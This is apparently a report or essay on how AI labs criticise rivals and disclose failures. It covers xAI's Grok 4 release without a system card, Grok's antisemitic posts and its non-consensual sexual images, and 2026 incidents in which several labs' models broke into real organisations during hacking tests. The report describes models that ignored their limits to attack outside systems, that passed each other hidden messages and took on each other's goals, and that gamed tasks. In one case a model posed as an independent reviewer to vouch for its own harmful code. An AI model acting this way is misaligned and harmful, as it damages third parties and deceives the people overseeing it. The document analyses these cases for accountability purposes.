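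Five years later, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, still saw a need for an independent organisation. Their *Sustaining strong safety culture for offshore oil and gas operations* suggested separating the Center from API. According to WorkBoat's *Offshore safety culture reform must go further*, they also wanted membership to be mandatory for every organisation in the offshore industry. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016), the director said "We'd love for everybody to be a member" and replied that the Center had already put several of the recommended programmes in place and shared its work with non-members.

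Some evidence suggests that safety has improved. World Oil's *Offshore oil and gas risk management improved, but still lacking* (2023) describes a later National Academies study which found that most of the industry in the Gulf had become considerably better at managing major risks, though progress was uneven and critical gaps remained. The Center's contribution is hard to judge because the government also acted. In autumn 2010, before the Center existed, the government imposed the safety rule that API had resisted, and it also replaced the offshore regulator.

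Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog about offshore safety, credits the Center with strengthening companies' safety systems and spreading good practice, but criticises it for not gathering enough data to assess the industry's performance. The 2023 study found "little evidence" that companies were working together on safety culture, according to Safety+Health's *More than a decade after Deepwater Horizon*. That was the main job the commission had wanted an independent institute to do.

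## Rivals' criticism of xAI over Grok, 2025 and 2026

When Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler in July 2025, individual researchers at other AI labs criticised xAI on social media. BP's rivals, by contrast, had criticised BP as companies, through executives testifying before Congress. The researchers were less concerned about the Hitler posts than about a safety report that xAI had not published.

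### The Hitler posts and the missing card

Late on July 7, 2025, xAI changed the code behind the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the change accidentally brought back old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler".

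xAI apologised and ran experiments to find out which instructions were responsible. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), it said that one of them told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. Grok therefore tended to go along with hateful posts when it should have refused. xAI removed the old code and published Grok's new instructions.

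On July 9 the company launched Grok 4, which Musk described as "Ph.D. level in everything". Earlier that day he had said Grok was "too eager to please", but Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025) reports that he and his team never mentioned the antisemitic posts during their hour-long demonstration.

Grok 4 soon had two problems of its own. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet, found jokes about the earlier scandal and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI fixed both by adjusting the model's instructions.

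The company had also released Grok 4 without a system card, the report in which a lab describes how it tested a model and what risks it found. In *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025), Nolan reports that several leading labs had promised the White House in 2023 that they would publish such reports for their most powerful models. xAI did not make that promise, but at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it signed a commitment to disclose its models' capabilities and inappropriate uses and to be open about its risk assessments. xAI did not reply when Nolan asked whether a system card for Grok 4 existed.

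### What the rival researchers said

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but that "it's not about competition". He also said that he appreciated xAI's scientists and engineers and did not want Grok to fail.

The blogger thezvi quotes the thread at length in *AI #125*. Barak considered MechaHitler "the smallest problem". He was more worried that xAI had released no information about tests for dangerous abilities, and that it was unclear whether the company had done any safety training on Grok 4. The model gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods. He also thought the companion characters xAI had introduced amplified the emotional dependence that some people develop on chatbots. He named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google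 DeepMind and Meta as labs that at least published a card with some test results.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless" and said it broke with the best practices of other major labs. Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* that Marks conceded Google and OpenAI "have issues" with their own safety reporting. But Marks said they did at least something to assess a model before release and recorded what they found.

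Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities, but he didn't give any results. Without a system card, outsiders could not tell whether he or the critics were right.

Barak and Marks spoke for themselves, and no company statement on the episode was found from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Microsoft, which develops AI models and also sells other companies' models through its Azure cloud service, did comment. It sold Grok 4, but told customers on its undated product page, *Grok 4*, that in its own tests the model was "less aligned" than others it had evaluated and offered in the same way, with a higher risk of harmful content.

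A lab benefits when its researchers speak as individuals. It may gain customers if they persuade people, and it can say it never made the accusation if they turn out to be wrong. It also avoids promising to always meet the standard itself. Any abuse is directed at the researchers rather than the lab. According to thezvi, many people answered even minimal requests for safety with lines such as "You are emblematic of the terminal rot of western civilization."

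The writer Sarah Constantin, whom thezvi also quotes, pointed out that people were discussing two different problems. xAI might have been careless, which would be a reason to boycott or criticise that company. Or nobody might know how to stop a model from behaving in surprising ways, which would be a reason to be careful with every company's models. thezvi thinks both explanations are true.

Barak and Marks mainly accused xAI of carelessness. Chang and Rim's experiments suggest that this is also the explanation less likely to harm Barak and Marks's own employers. But Barak warned the whole industry that labs would be badly prepared for larger problems if they did not practise testing and openness on today's.

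### Did the critics' own labs follow the practice?

xAI had clearly departed from what other labs did, but the others did not all follow the practice fully either. The table compares Grok 4 with what Marks and Nolan reported about OpenAI and Google.

| Practice | xAI, for Grok 4 | OpenAI and Google |
|---|---|---|
| Test for risks before release | Hendrycks said it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results | Yes, according to Marks |
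| Publish safety information | Nothing in July 2025 | Yes, for most of their most powerful models |
| Publish the card by the day of release | No | Not always |

In the thread as thezvi quotes it, Barak did not mention that OpenAI, his employer, had also released models before their cards. Marks was more open about other labs' faults, but the two labs he named compete with his employer, Anthropic. Neither he nor Nolan mentions a late card from Anthropic. Marks has since made a harsher remark that applies to Anthropic too. Fortune (2026) reports that in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

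Until a lab publishes a model's card, people use the model without knowing what the lab found. Critics objected to this in xAI's case. A late card is still better than none, because outsiders can eventually check the lab's work. An OpenAI researcher who criticises a missing card has a stronger case if OpenAI publishes its own cards on time.

The Seoul commitment would have been a stronger basis for criticism than industry practice. A company accused of ignoring industry practice can point to its rivals' lapses, but those lapses don't release it from a promise it signed. Neither Barak nor Marks mentions Seoul in the remarks that Al-Sibai, Nolan and thezvi quote. As Nolan describes it, though, the commitment set no deadline for publishing, so xAI could have argued that its report was still coming.

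### The card that came six weeks later

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, six weeks after the model's release. It was the company's first. The results suggest that Barak had been right to worry more about dangerous abilities than about the Hitler posts. On a test of practical virology, Grok 4 scored 60 percent through the interface for businesses and 71 percent in the consumer version, compared with 22.1 percent for human experts. It also beat experts at finding mistakes in biological lab procedures.

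In July, Marks had wondered whether xAI's test results would call for additional safeguards. By August, xAI had decided that they did, and it had added filters to all its products to block help with biological weapons, along with similar filters for chemical weapons.

The card did not settle whether Hendrycks was right. xAI reported results for the versions of Grok 4 "now available", including the safety instructions it had added, but did not say which tests it had run before July 9. A month later, the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) did state that xAI had evaluated that model before releasing it.

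There was also reason to doubt some of the results. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1 percent of the harmful requests in its main test, even when users tried to trick it. But *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, reports that about a week after the card appeared, the model complied with a direct request for help making a nerve agent, though it refused soon afterwards. The post suggests that xAI may have tested only requests that openly stated a wish to do harm. That would fit the company's policy, which told Grok to refuse when a user's intent to harm was clear.

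The post also criticises the safety policy that xAI published with the card. Under this policy, xAI would accept the risk of losing control of a model if the model lied on fewer than half the questions in a benchmark called MASK. Its 1,000 questions test whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In one, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Lying about mammoths to please an employer is poor evidence of whether a model would pursue secret goals of its own.

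xAI soon released a model that exceeded even this limit. Grok 4 lied on 43 percent of the questions, but a coding model that xAI released the week after publishing the policy lied on 71.9 percent. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant, but the policy contained no exception for coding models.

xAI also changed the card without announcing it. The first version said that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Grok 4's hacking skills. Within two days xAI removed the institute's name, but it kept the claim that outside tests had found those skills to be weaker than a human professional's.

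Rivals can see at once that a card is missing, but they need time and expertise to show that it is poor. A lab can therefore end the easiest criticism by publishing something, much as chemical companies could join Responsible Care and report on themselves. Publishing the cards may not have changed much inside xAI. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* cites a former employee who told The Verge, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company." The former employee also said Musk saw safety measures as censorship. The source is anonymous and had left the company, so these remarks are weak evidence of what the remaining staff were doing.

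### Did the criticism persuade xAI?

The timing suggests that the criticism may have prompted xAI to publish model cards. xAI had not published one for any earlier model, and it did so within six weeks of researchers at two rival labs criticizing it for this. It later published cards for Grok 4 Fast in September, Grok 4.1 in November and, as its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) shows, Grok 4.20 the following April. It published the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* under a newer trading name, SpaceXAI.

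But xAI had other reasons to publish. In February 2025 it had released a draft safety policy and promised an updated version within three months. By August the update was about three months overdue, and xAI published it together with the card. It might have published both even if Barak and Marks had not criticized it, although their criticism could have made the delay more embarrassing.

The European Union had also just released a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. xAI says in the August card that its results cover versions available to customers "including in the EU", so it may have had European rules in mind. Journalists were asking for the card, and business customers needed information about the model that they could not get from rivals' posts. Microsoft's product page directs customers to xAI's card, so at least that wording was probably written after the card appeared.

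The filters are a better example of pressure working quickly, though it did not come from rivals. An anonymous member of the online forum LessWrong tested Grok 4 on July 10 and 11 and found that it lacked basic protections. In *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), the tester reported on July 15 that xAI had added simple keyword filters, and on July 16 reported speaking to a member of xAI's safety staff. The filters did not stop any of the methods in the post. Public evidence of a particular weakness seems to have brought a superficial response within days.

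California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act may help explain why xAI kept publishing cards after the first one. In its safety policy of December 30, 2025, xAI (2025) states that it complies with the act. The act cannot explain why xAI started publishing cards, because the first card came before it.

The rivals' criticism probably had some effect on when xAI published, and perhaps on whether it did, which gives some support to the view that safety norms depend on public blame. However, xAI has not said why it changed, and so many people were pressing it at once that outsiders cannot tell how much the rivals contributed. xAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which six large developers share information about risks, so its rivals could not have raised the matter with it there as a fellow member.

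### The sexual images

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card*, dated November 17, 2025, listed filters meant to reject requests for child sexual abuse material. Within weeks, Grok was at the centre of a scandal over this kind of harm. Users on X could reply to a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to show the person in a bikini or transparent clothing, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Most of the requests targeted women and girls. According to CNN, Grok produced sexual images of women and children without their consent for weeks before xAI stepped in.

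On January 9, 2026, xAI limited image generation to paying users. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia blocked it the day after. The filters described in the November system card may have failed, or they may not have covered edits to photographs. Either way, anyone who took the card as assurance about Grok as a whole would have been misled. A system card provides little evidence about features that its tests leave out.

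No rival lab appears to have commented on the scandal as a company, and there was no obvious equivalent of Barak's thread. Rivals had less to add this time because governments were already acting and anyone could see what was wrong with these pictures, whereas it takes some expertise to notice that a lab has not tested a model for dangerous biological knowledge. The experiments on spillover also suggest that a rival does best to stay silent while people blame only the company that failed.

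OpenAI might have had another reason to be careful about criticizing xAI. CNN cites a February Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, after she opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised and was for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denied. OpenAI would have invited awkward questions if it had criticized xAI over sexual images of real people who never agreed to them while preparing to allow pornography itself, even though pornography written for consenting adults is very different.

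### Musk, Altman and the deaths

On January 20, less than two weeks after xAI restricted Grok's image tool, Musk attacked OpenAI's safety record. He was responding to a post on X that linked ChatGPT to nine deaths, including a murder-suicide. He wrote, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT," according to The Independent's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman clash over ChatGPT murder-suicide* (2026).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Musk sometimes complained that ChatGPT was too restrictive and now claimed it was too relaxed. He wrote that almost a billion people used it and that some of them might be in very fragile mental states. He said OpenAI had to protect vulnerable users without making ChatGPT less useful to everyone else, an account that TechRadar's *It is genuinely hard* describes as unusually candid.

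Altman then criticized Musk's own companies. He said that more than 50 people had apparently died in crashes related to Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and that a ride in a car using it had left him feeling unsafe. He added that he wouldn't "even start on some of the Grok decisions". NDTV's *Don't Let Your Loved Ones Use It* quotes his parting accusation that Musk took the saying "every accusation is a confession" very far. It also cites a lower death toll from a 2024 report, which linked Autopilot to over two dozen deaths in nearly 1,000 crashes.

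Neither man's numbers could show whose product was more dangerous. Among nearly a billion people, some will die by suicide or violence whatever software they use, so one would need to know whether ChatGPT made those deaths more likely. Similarly, a count of Autopilot crashes has to be compared with how far people drove using it and how often they would have crashed without it. The nine deaths could still reveal serious faults in ChatGPT, but only if each case were investigated.

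Musk did propose a general standard. Complex's *ChatGPT Murder-Suicide* quotes another post in which he called the case "diabolical" and said that a safe AI must seek the truth as far as possible. A chatbot that refuses to confirm a user's delusions might well prevent some harm. But Musk did not say whether Grok met this standard or how anyone could measure it, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could have proved to him that it had complied.

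Altman's reply illustrates the harm from exposure in the earlier payoff example. Musk's critics did not have to search for faults, because governments had just been blocking Grok. But Altman did not ask xAI for anything specific, such as published tests of its image tool. In reports of the exchange, there is no mention of either company changing anything because of it. Anyone following it would have learned that two of the best-known people in AI thought each other's products were killing people. That may have lowered trust in AI companies generally more than it helped either man.

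### Blame with and without a rule

xAI could answer part of Barak and Marks's criticism by publishing a card with proper tests, and outsiders could check whether it had done so. The criticism also bound their own labs to some extent, because anyone could apply it to the next model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Musk's warning gave OpenAI no similar way to answer it, and Altman responded mainly by scrutinizing Musk.

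The results fit this difference. xAI began publishing cards after July 2025, even if rivals were only part of the reason. Musk and Altman kept quarrelling, and by July 2026 they were arguing about each other's finances instead, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors*.

But the two episodes differ in other ways that could explain the results. The July critics were researchers, one of whom said he admired xAI's engineers, while the January critics were chief executives with a long personal feud. xAI also had an easier request to meet, because publishing a document takes much less work than making a chatbot safe for a person in crisis. Even criticism tied to a rule might have achieved little in January if the rule had required either company to give up a popular product.

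Rivals may find it harder to criticise xAI in future. Willison (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus, a data centre belonging to SpaceX and xAI. If Marks called another Grok release reckless, he would be criticising one of his employer's suppliers.

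## AI models that broke into outside systems during tests, 2026

Any rival could see that xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card, but outsiders usually depend on a lab to report failures in its private tests. In the summer of 2026, four frontier labs had such failures to report, and they handled the reporting very differently.

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each reached at least one real organisation during tests of hacking ability. In a "capture the flag" exercise, a model tries to break into the computers of a made-up company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Labs run such tests with some of the model's usual safeguards switched off to measure the most it can do, which is safe only if the model can't reach a real organisation.

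### From July to September

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had accessed some of the company's internal datasets and credentials earlier that week. Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. On July 21, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. The models had been taking a hacking test and had gone to Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the breach "a significant security incident" (quoted in Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026).

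Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23. By the next day it had found three incidents, all in tests built by Irregular, a contractor that checks models for several labs. On July 27 Anthropic told Irregular and two of the three affected organisations, but it could not reach the third. It told the public on July 30.

In early August, OpenAI disclosed further incidents in outside tests of its models, one at Irregular and others at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In a report quoted by Willison, AISI counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 test runs, most of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm. AISI had given the models internet access on purpose. It ran these tests from July 25 to 28, only days after OpenAI's admission, so even a government safety body evidently did not change its tests at once in response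 to news of one lab's failure.

Meta and Google spoke only after journalists had found out about the break-ins. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited unnamed sources who said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. On August 5, Meta confirmed a break-in, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), but WUWM (2026) reported that the company would not give more details of what the model did. Google confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the Google break-ins.

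| Lab | When it knew | When the public learned | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face incident) | July 20 | July 21 | Hugging Face reported the intrusion |
| Anthropic | July 24 | July 30 | Anthropic searched its own records |
| Meta | Late July | August 5 | The Information reported the break-in |
| Google | Late July | September 18 | The Wall Street Journal reported the break-ins |

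The late July dates come from Irregular, which told Sabin it had notified all the relevant labs by then. OpenAI's date is generous to the company, because some of its staff had noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet without permission. But the people who handled the first security alert in July did not understand what that meant.

### What the labs wrote about one another

None of the four labs called a rival reckless in its statement. In the earlier payoff example, blaming a rival is dangerous for a lab that may have the same fault, and all four labs had reason to think they might. The labs differed in how they used each other's failures in their statements.

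Anthropic twice encouraged other labs to review their own tests, besides commending OpenAI and listing four ways in which their incidents differed.

Meta instead pointed to similarities, saying in the statement Willison quotes that its model had exploited a weakness "in a manner similar to previously-reported instances with other companies". A lab that discloses third can make its failure look ordinary by mentioning the first two. But Chang and Rim found that blame spreads more when a problem looks common, so the comparison that protects Meta may harm the other labs.

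OpenAI also described the problem as a general one. In July it predicted that such incidents would become more common as models improved. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, called the break-in a "warning shot" for the company and the world, and said the risks would need the whole industry's attention. Union Carbide's chairman had a similar motive for calling Bhopal an industry issue. OpenAI had better evidence that the problem was general by then, because two rivals had also reported break-ins. It also wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and described its own mistakes at length, which makes the appeal to the industry look less like an excuse.

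Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, said that the company took safe development seriously, had contacted the affected companies, and had worked with its "training partner" on changes to that partner's tests. Google's statement, as Sabin quotes it, did not compare Gemini with any rival's model.

Hugging Face, the best-known victim, was friendlier to OpenAI than many bystanders. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. He said no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. Hugging Face later posted a joking note on its website telling AI agents where to find one set of test answers, so they would have "no need to hack us".

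Delangue's praise is not independent evidence that OpenAI behaved well, because OpenAI published it at the end of its own announcement and was giving Hugging Face access to a restricted programme for security teams. His argument for openness also suits Hugging Face's business of hosting open models. Still, after his praise, a rival that attacked OpenAI would have sounded angrier than Hugging Face, the victim.

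People outside the four labs made sharper demands. Forlini quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University. Toner wanted far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it", and more information about how labs use their models internally. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who had called for a transcript, wanted to know whether the model in charge was aware of the hacking or whether the models working under it had drifted from its goals. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, posted 13 points to explore. The day before Forlini's article, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating.

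OpenAI partly answered Schulman's question in its August report. Many copies of the model, working on separate tasks, had found a way to leave one another messages. Some dropped their own tasks and adopted goals from other copies, while a few refused to take part. OpenAI had promised more details in its first announcement, before Toner and Schulman spoke, so it might have published all this anyway. But Toner and Schulman had asked questions that a report could answer, unlike Musk's warning about ChatGPT, and readers could check the report against those questions.

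In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic thanked OpenAI for sharing details of the Hugging Face incident and described simulations based partly on it. Anthropic had deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which cheating could earn a reward. In the simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. The research is useful to every lab, but it also let Anthropic suggest that its care in training had spared it a worse failure.

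### Anthropic's second look at its own incidents

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. An operational failure means that people set up the test badly, while an alignment failure means that the model does something its developers would not want, even given what it knows. Calling an incident an alignment failure is likely to spread more blame to other labs, since they all train models.

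Anthropic's main evidence was that the models had described their surroundings as a simulation in their written reasoning. Its testers had also wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. By August 31, the company was describing the incidents as both a security failure and a sign of two alignment problems. In September, Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

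The new evidence came mostly from rerunning the incidents. Researchers went back to a chosen point in the record, changed what the model could see, and let it continue. Stronger signs that the situation was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but didn't meaningfully change its behaviour. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous, which suggests that believing nothing was real was not its only reason for attacking.

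Researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output without the earlier history. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the original model's reasoning was biased, because it had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it carry on with its task, and that the model had been reckless about the possible harm.

The other models had different weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model had stopped by itself once it realised its target was real, and in July Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. In most of the reruns, however, the same model kept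 attacking.

The table sets Anthropic's four July differences beside what it had found by September.

| How Anthropic distinguished itself from OpenAI in July | What it had found by September |
|---|---|
| It discovered the incidents through a proactive review | The review had missed a fourth incident, from January |
| Its models used an open internet connection, not an unknown software flaw | No change |
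| The failure was more operational than a matter of alignment | The models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness |
| Its newest model stopped after realising the target was real | In most reruns, that model carried on |

Only the second difference still fully holds. The first was always a little odd, because Anthropic started its "proactive" review in response to OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic also mentioned that the affected organisations had not noticed anything, which is better evidence of how long the break-ins went undetected than of how serious they were. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. It then searched about 481 million records, compared with 141,006 in July, and found no other case as severe.

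The two companies' models reached the internet in different ways, but what they did next had some of the same causes. According to OpenAI's August report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the models discussed with one another during the incident. In two of Anthropic's three original incidents, the model likewise went looking elsewhere after it had trouble reaching its intended target. Neither lab had live monitoring on the tests that went wrong. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it used by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

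Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a correction that made it look worse. It had warned in July that its account could change, and it said in September that it had worked quickly to disclose the incidents soon. But it could have described what happened and left comparisons with its rivals for later. It made the comparison within ten days of OpenAI's admission, before it understood its own case.

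On the favourable side, Anthropic says in its September assessment that the models stayed within their assigned tasks, never tried to hide what they had done, and showed no new kind of misalignment. But the assessment leaves out AISI's tests. In the most serious case from those tests, Mythos 5 set up a second account, posed as an independent reviewer, and vouched for its own harmful code. Anthropic said it would assess that incident separately. In simulations of its own incidents, Anthropic found that its newer models still took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. These figures may not apply to real systems, because the incidents were simulated and the newer models said so before acting.

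### How blame moved to Irregular

Anthropic attributed the open internet connection to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". It named and thanked the partner, Irregular, but said it would approach the fixes as though Anthropic alone were responsible, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture". Meta's spokesperson more bluntly blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Within days, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported on Irregular as the contractor common to the incidents.

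In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular accepted part of the blame, acknowledging that internet access was "unintentionally made available" in a few of its tests and that some models then took offensive action in the real world. The company told Reuters that Meta's case was the same issue Anthropic had already disclosed and did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Irregular also said it had no open issues and was writing a white paper on how to run such tests safely.

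In September, Irregular confirmed that Google's incidents were part of the same issue. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, the technology reporter Ana Maria Constantin (2026) argues that this changes how people should read the whole series. The incidents would show what models can do if four labs had separately lost control of four models, but they show how labs manage suppliers if one supplier set up its tests badly.

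A simple calculation supports part of her argument. Suppose that any one testing company has a 10 percent chance of leaving a connection open, an invented figure. If four labs each used a different company, and the companies made their mistakes independently, the chance of all four connections being open would be

$$0.1^4 = 0.0001,$$

or one in 10,000. Four failures would then be strong evidence that the whole industry tested carelessly. If all four labs use the same company and the same set-up, the chance is simply 10 percent. Four announcements about one contractor's error are therefore not much more alarming, as evidence about testing, than one announcement.

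The four cases are still evidence about the models, because an open connection explains how a model could reach a real company but not why it attacked one. Google said Gemini ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real, whereas Opus 4.7 carried on. The labs could learn a lot from such differences if they publish enough detail for others to compare. Given Anthropic's reruns, a model stopping once is weak evidence that it would stop again.

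Blaming Irregular also doesn't explain the Hugging Face incident, which happened in OpenAI's own test environment. The labs could have checked the contractor's work. Anthropic admitted that both sides should have verified the connections before testing began and read the records more thoroughly. Sabin reports that a source told Axios the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. Irregular is a convenient company to blame because it makes its money from frontier labs and has little to gain from saying publicly that its customers were careless.

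The shared contractor did give the labs a way to raise standards. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These testers should:

- isolate tests from the internet by default and check the isolation each time
- make sure that the task can be solved
- tell the model plainly what it may not touch
- monitor each run as it happens

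If Irregular adopts these practices for all its customers, OpenAI, Meta and Google will benefit without having agreed to them. Although a lab has no power to make its rivals test more safely, it can refuse to hire a tester that uses unsafe practices. Chemical manufacturers similarly influenced the distributors that handled their products.

### Did mild treatment make later disclosures easier?

If blame discourages disclosure, the gentle treatment of OpenAI should have made it easier for other labs to come forward. Anthropic, which fits this prediction best, praised OpenAI, followed its example, and published a longer account than OpenAI's first announcement. But Anthropic began its review only two days after OpenAI's admission, before anyone could tell how lenient the reaction would be. Leniency therefore probably didn't prompt the review, though it may have influenced the decision to publish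 a week later.

Meta and Google fit the pattern less well. Both had seen OpenAI and Anthropic disclose, but neither spoke until the press had the story. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google learned of its incidents at the end of July and felt they did not require public disclosure. Google, as quoted by Willison, reasoned that Gemini had caused the companies no harm and had stopped each time. By that standard, Anthropic could have kept quiet about its research model, which had also stopped by itself.

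Disclosures became slower and less detailed over the summer. This may have been because labs were learning to fear blame, because the later labs had less to add once Irregular's error was public, or because the labs most willing to disclose went first. Four labs are too few to tell these explanations apart.

OpenAI's rivals and Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, responded kindly, but Fortune (2026) described significant pressure from security researchers, executives and much of the AI industry for OpenAI to share what it had learned. OpenAI's disclosures also turned out to be incomplete. On July 28 the company said it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had used public wikis to exchange messages and had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, in May. In October the foundation that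 runs Wikipedia found traces of OpenAI's agents on its sites. OpenAI may not have known about all of this in July, but the kind response from its rivals and Hugging Face clearly wasn't enough to ensure full disclosure.

The information in OpenAI's admission probably mattered more than the tone of the response, because it showed Anthropic what to look for. Anthropic's search uncovered the misconfiguration, which Irregular had not known about, and within days Irregular was notifying other labs. So OpenAI's disclosure probably led, through Anthropic and Irregular, to the discovery of Google's and Meta's incidents too. Google benefited from these disclosures but declined to make one of its own.

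**Fear of exposure** is a strong rival explanation. A lab that expects someone else to reveal a failure does better to reveal it first. If $D$ is the cost of disclosing now, $E$ the larger cost if somebody else exposes the failure, and $q$ the chance of that happening, the lab gains by disclosing when

$$q \times E > D.$$

If $D$ is 20 and $E$ is 50, a lab does better to disclose when $q$ is above 40 percent. Suppose each person who knows the secret has an independent 3 percent chance of leaking it. With ten people, $q$ is about 26 percent and the lab stays silent, but with thirty, $q$ is about 60 percent and it discloses. If leniency towards an earlier lab lowers $D$ from 20 to 12, the lab discloses even with ten people, because the expected loss from exposure is 0.26 × 50 = 13. Leniency and fear of exposure can therefore lead to the same decision, and an outsider who sees only the decision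 cannot tell which caused it.

OpenAI had good reason to expect exposure because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and was reconstructing it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's staff did not realise that their models had broken out a second time until that disclosure. Anthropic had more of a choice, because the two organisations its models reached had noticed nothing. But once it had told them and Irregular, it could no longer count on secrecy. Meta and Google apparently risked staying silent, and both were exposed. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* noted that by August Irregular's website already listed Google as a customer, so a reporter had an obvious reason to ask about Gemini.

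A legal duty to disclose explains less. If the law had plainly required labs to tell the public, Google could hardly have said that its break-ins did not warrant disclosure. Labs may have had to notify the organisations they broke into, but that is a separate duty. Plans to sell shares may have added pressure to disclose. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares at valuations above $1 trillion. A company about to list takes a large risk if it hides a serious failure from buyers. Meta and Google had been listed for years and were slower to speak, which fits this explanation, though they also had obligations to their investors.

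Some critics thought the labs were seeking publicity. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta mocked Anthropic's announcement as a boast: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." Willison links to a commentary on whether OpenAI's incident was a runaway agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". A break-in advertises how capable a model is, and OpenAI also used its announcement to encourage security teams to apply for access to its models. But Anthropic's announcement was a poor advertisement, because the company stressed that Claude had used basic techniques and found no complex weaknesses. Anthropic's September finding that its models had been reckless is even harder to explain as marketing.

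The charge of negligence is better supported. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, told Nolan that Anthropic's review and quick disclosure were encouraging but that the apparent lack of live monitoring was concerning. Both Anthropic and OpenAI later conceded that their monitoring had gaps. This makes it harder to treat the incidents as blameless, because managers had decided how closely to watch the tests. Critics can fault that decision without punishing a lab for reporting what happened.

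### Officials respond to the labs as a group

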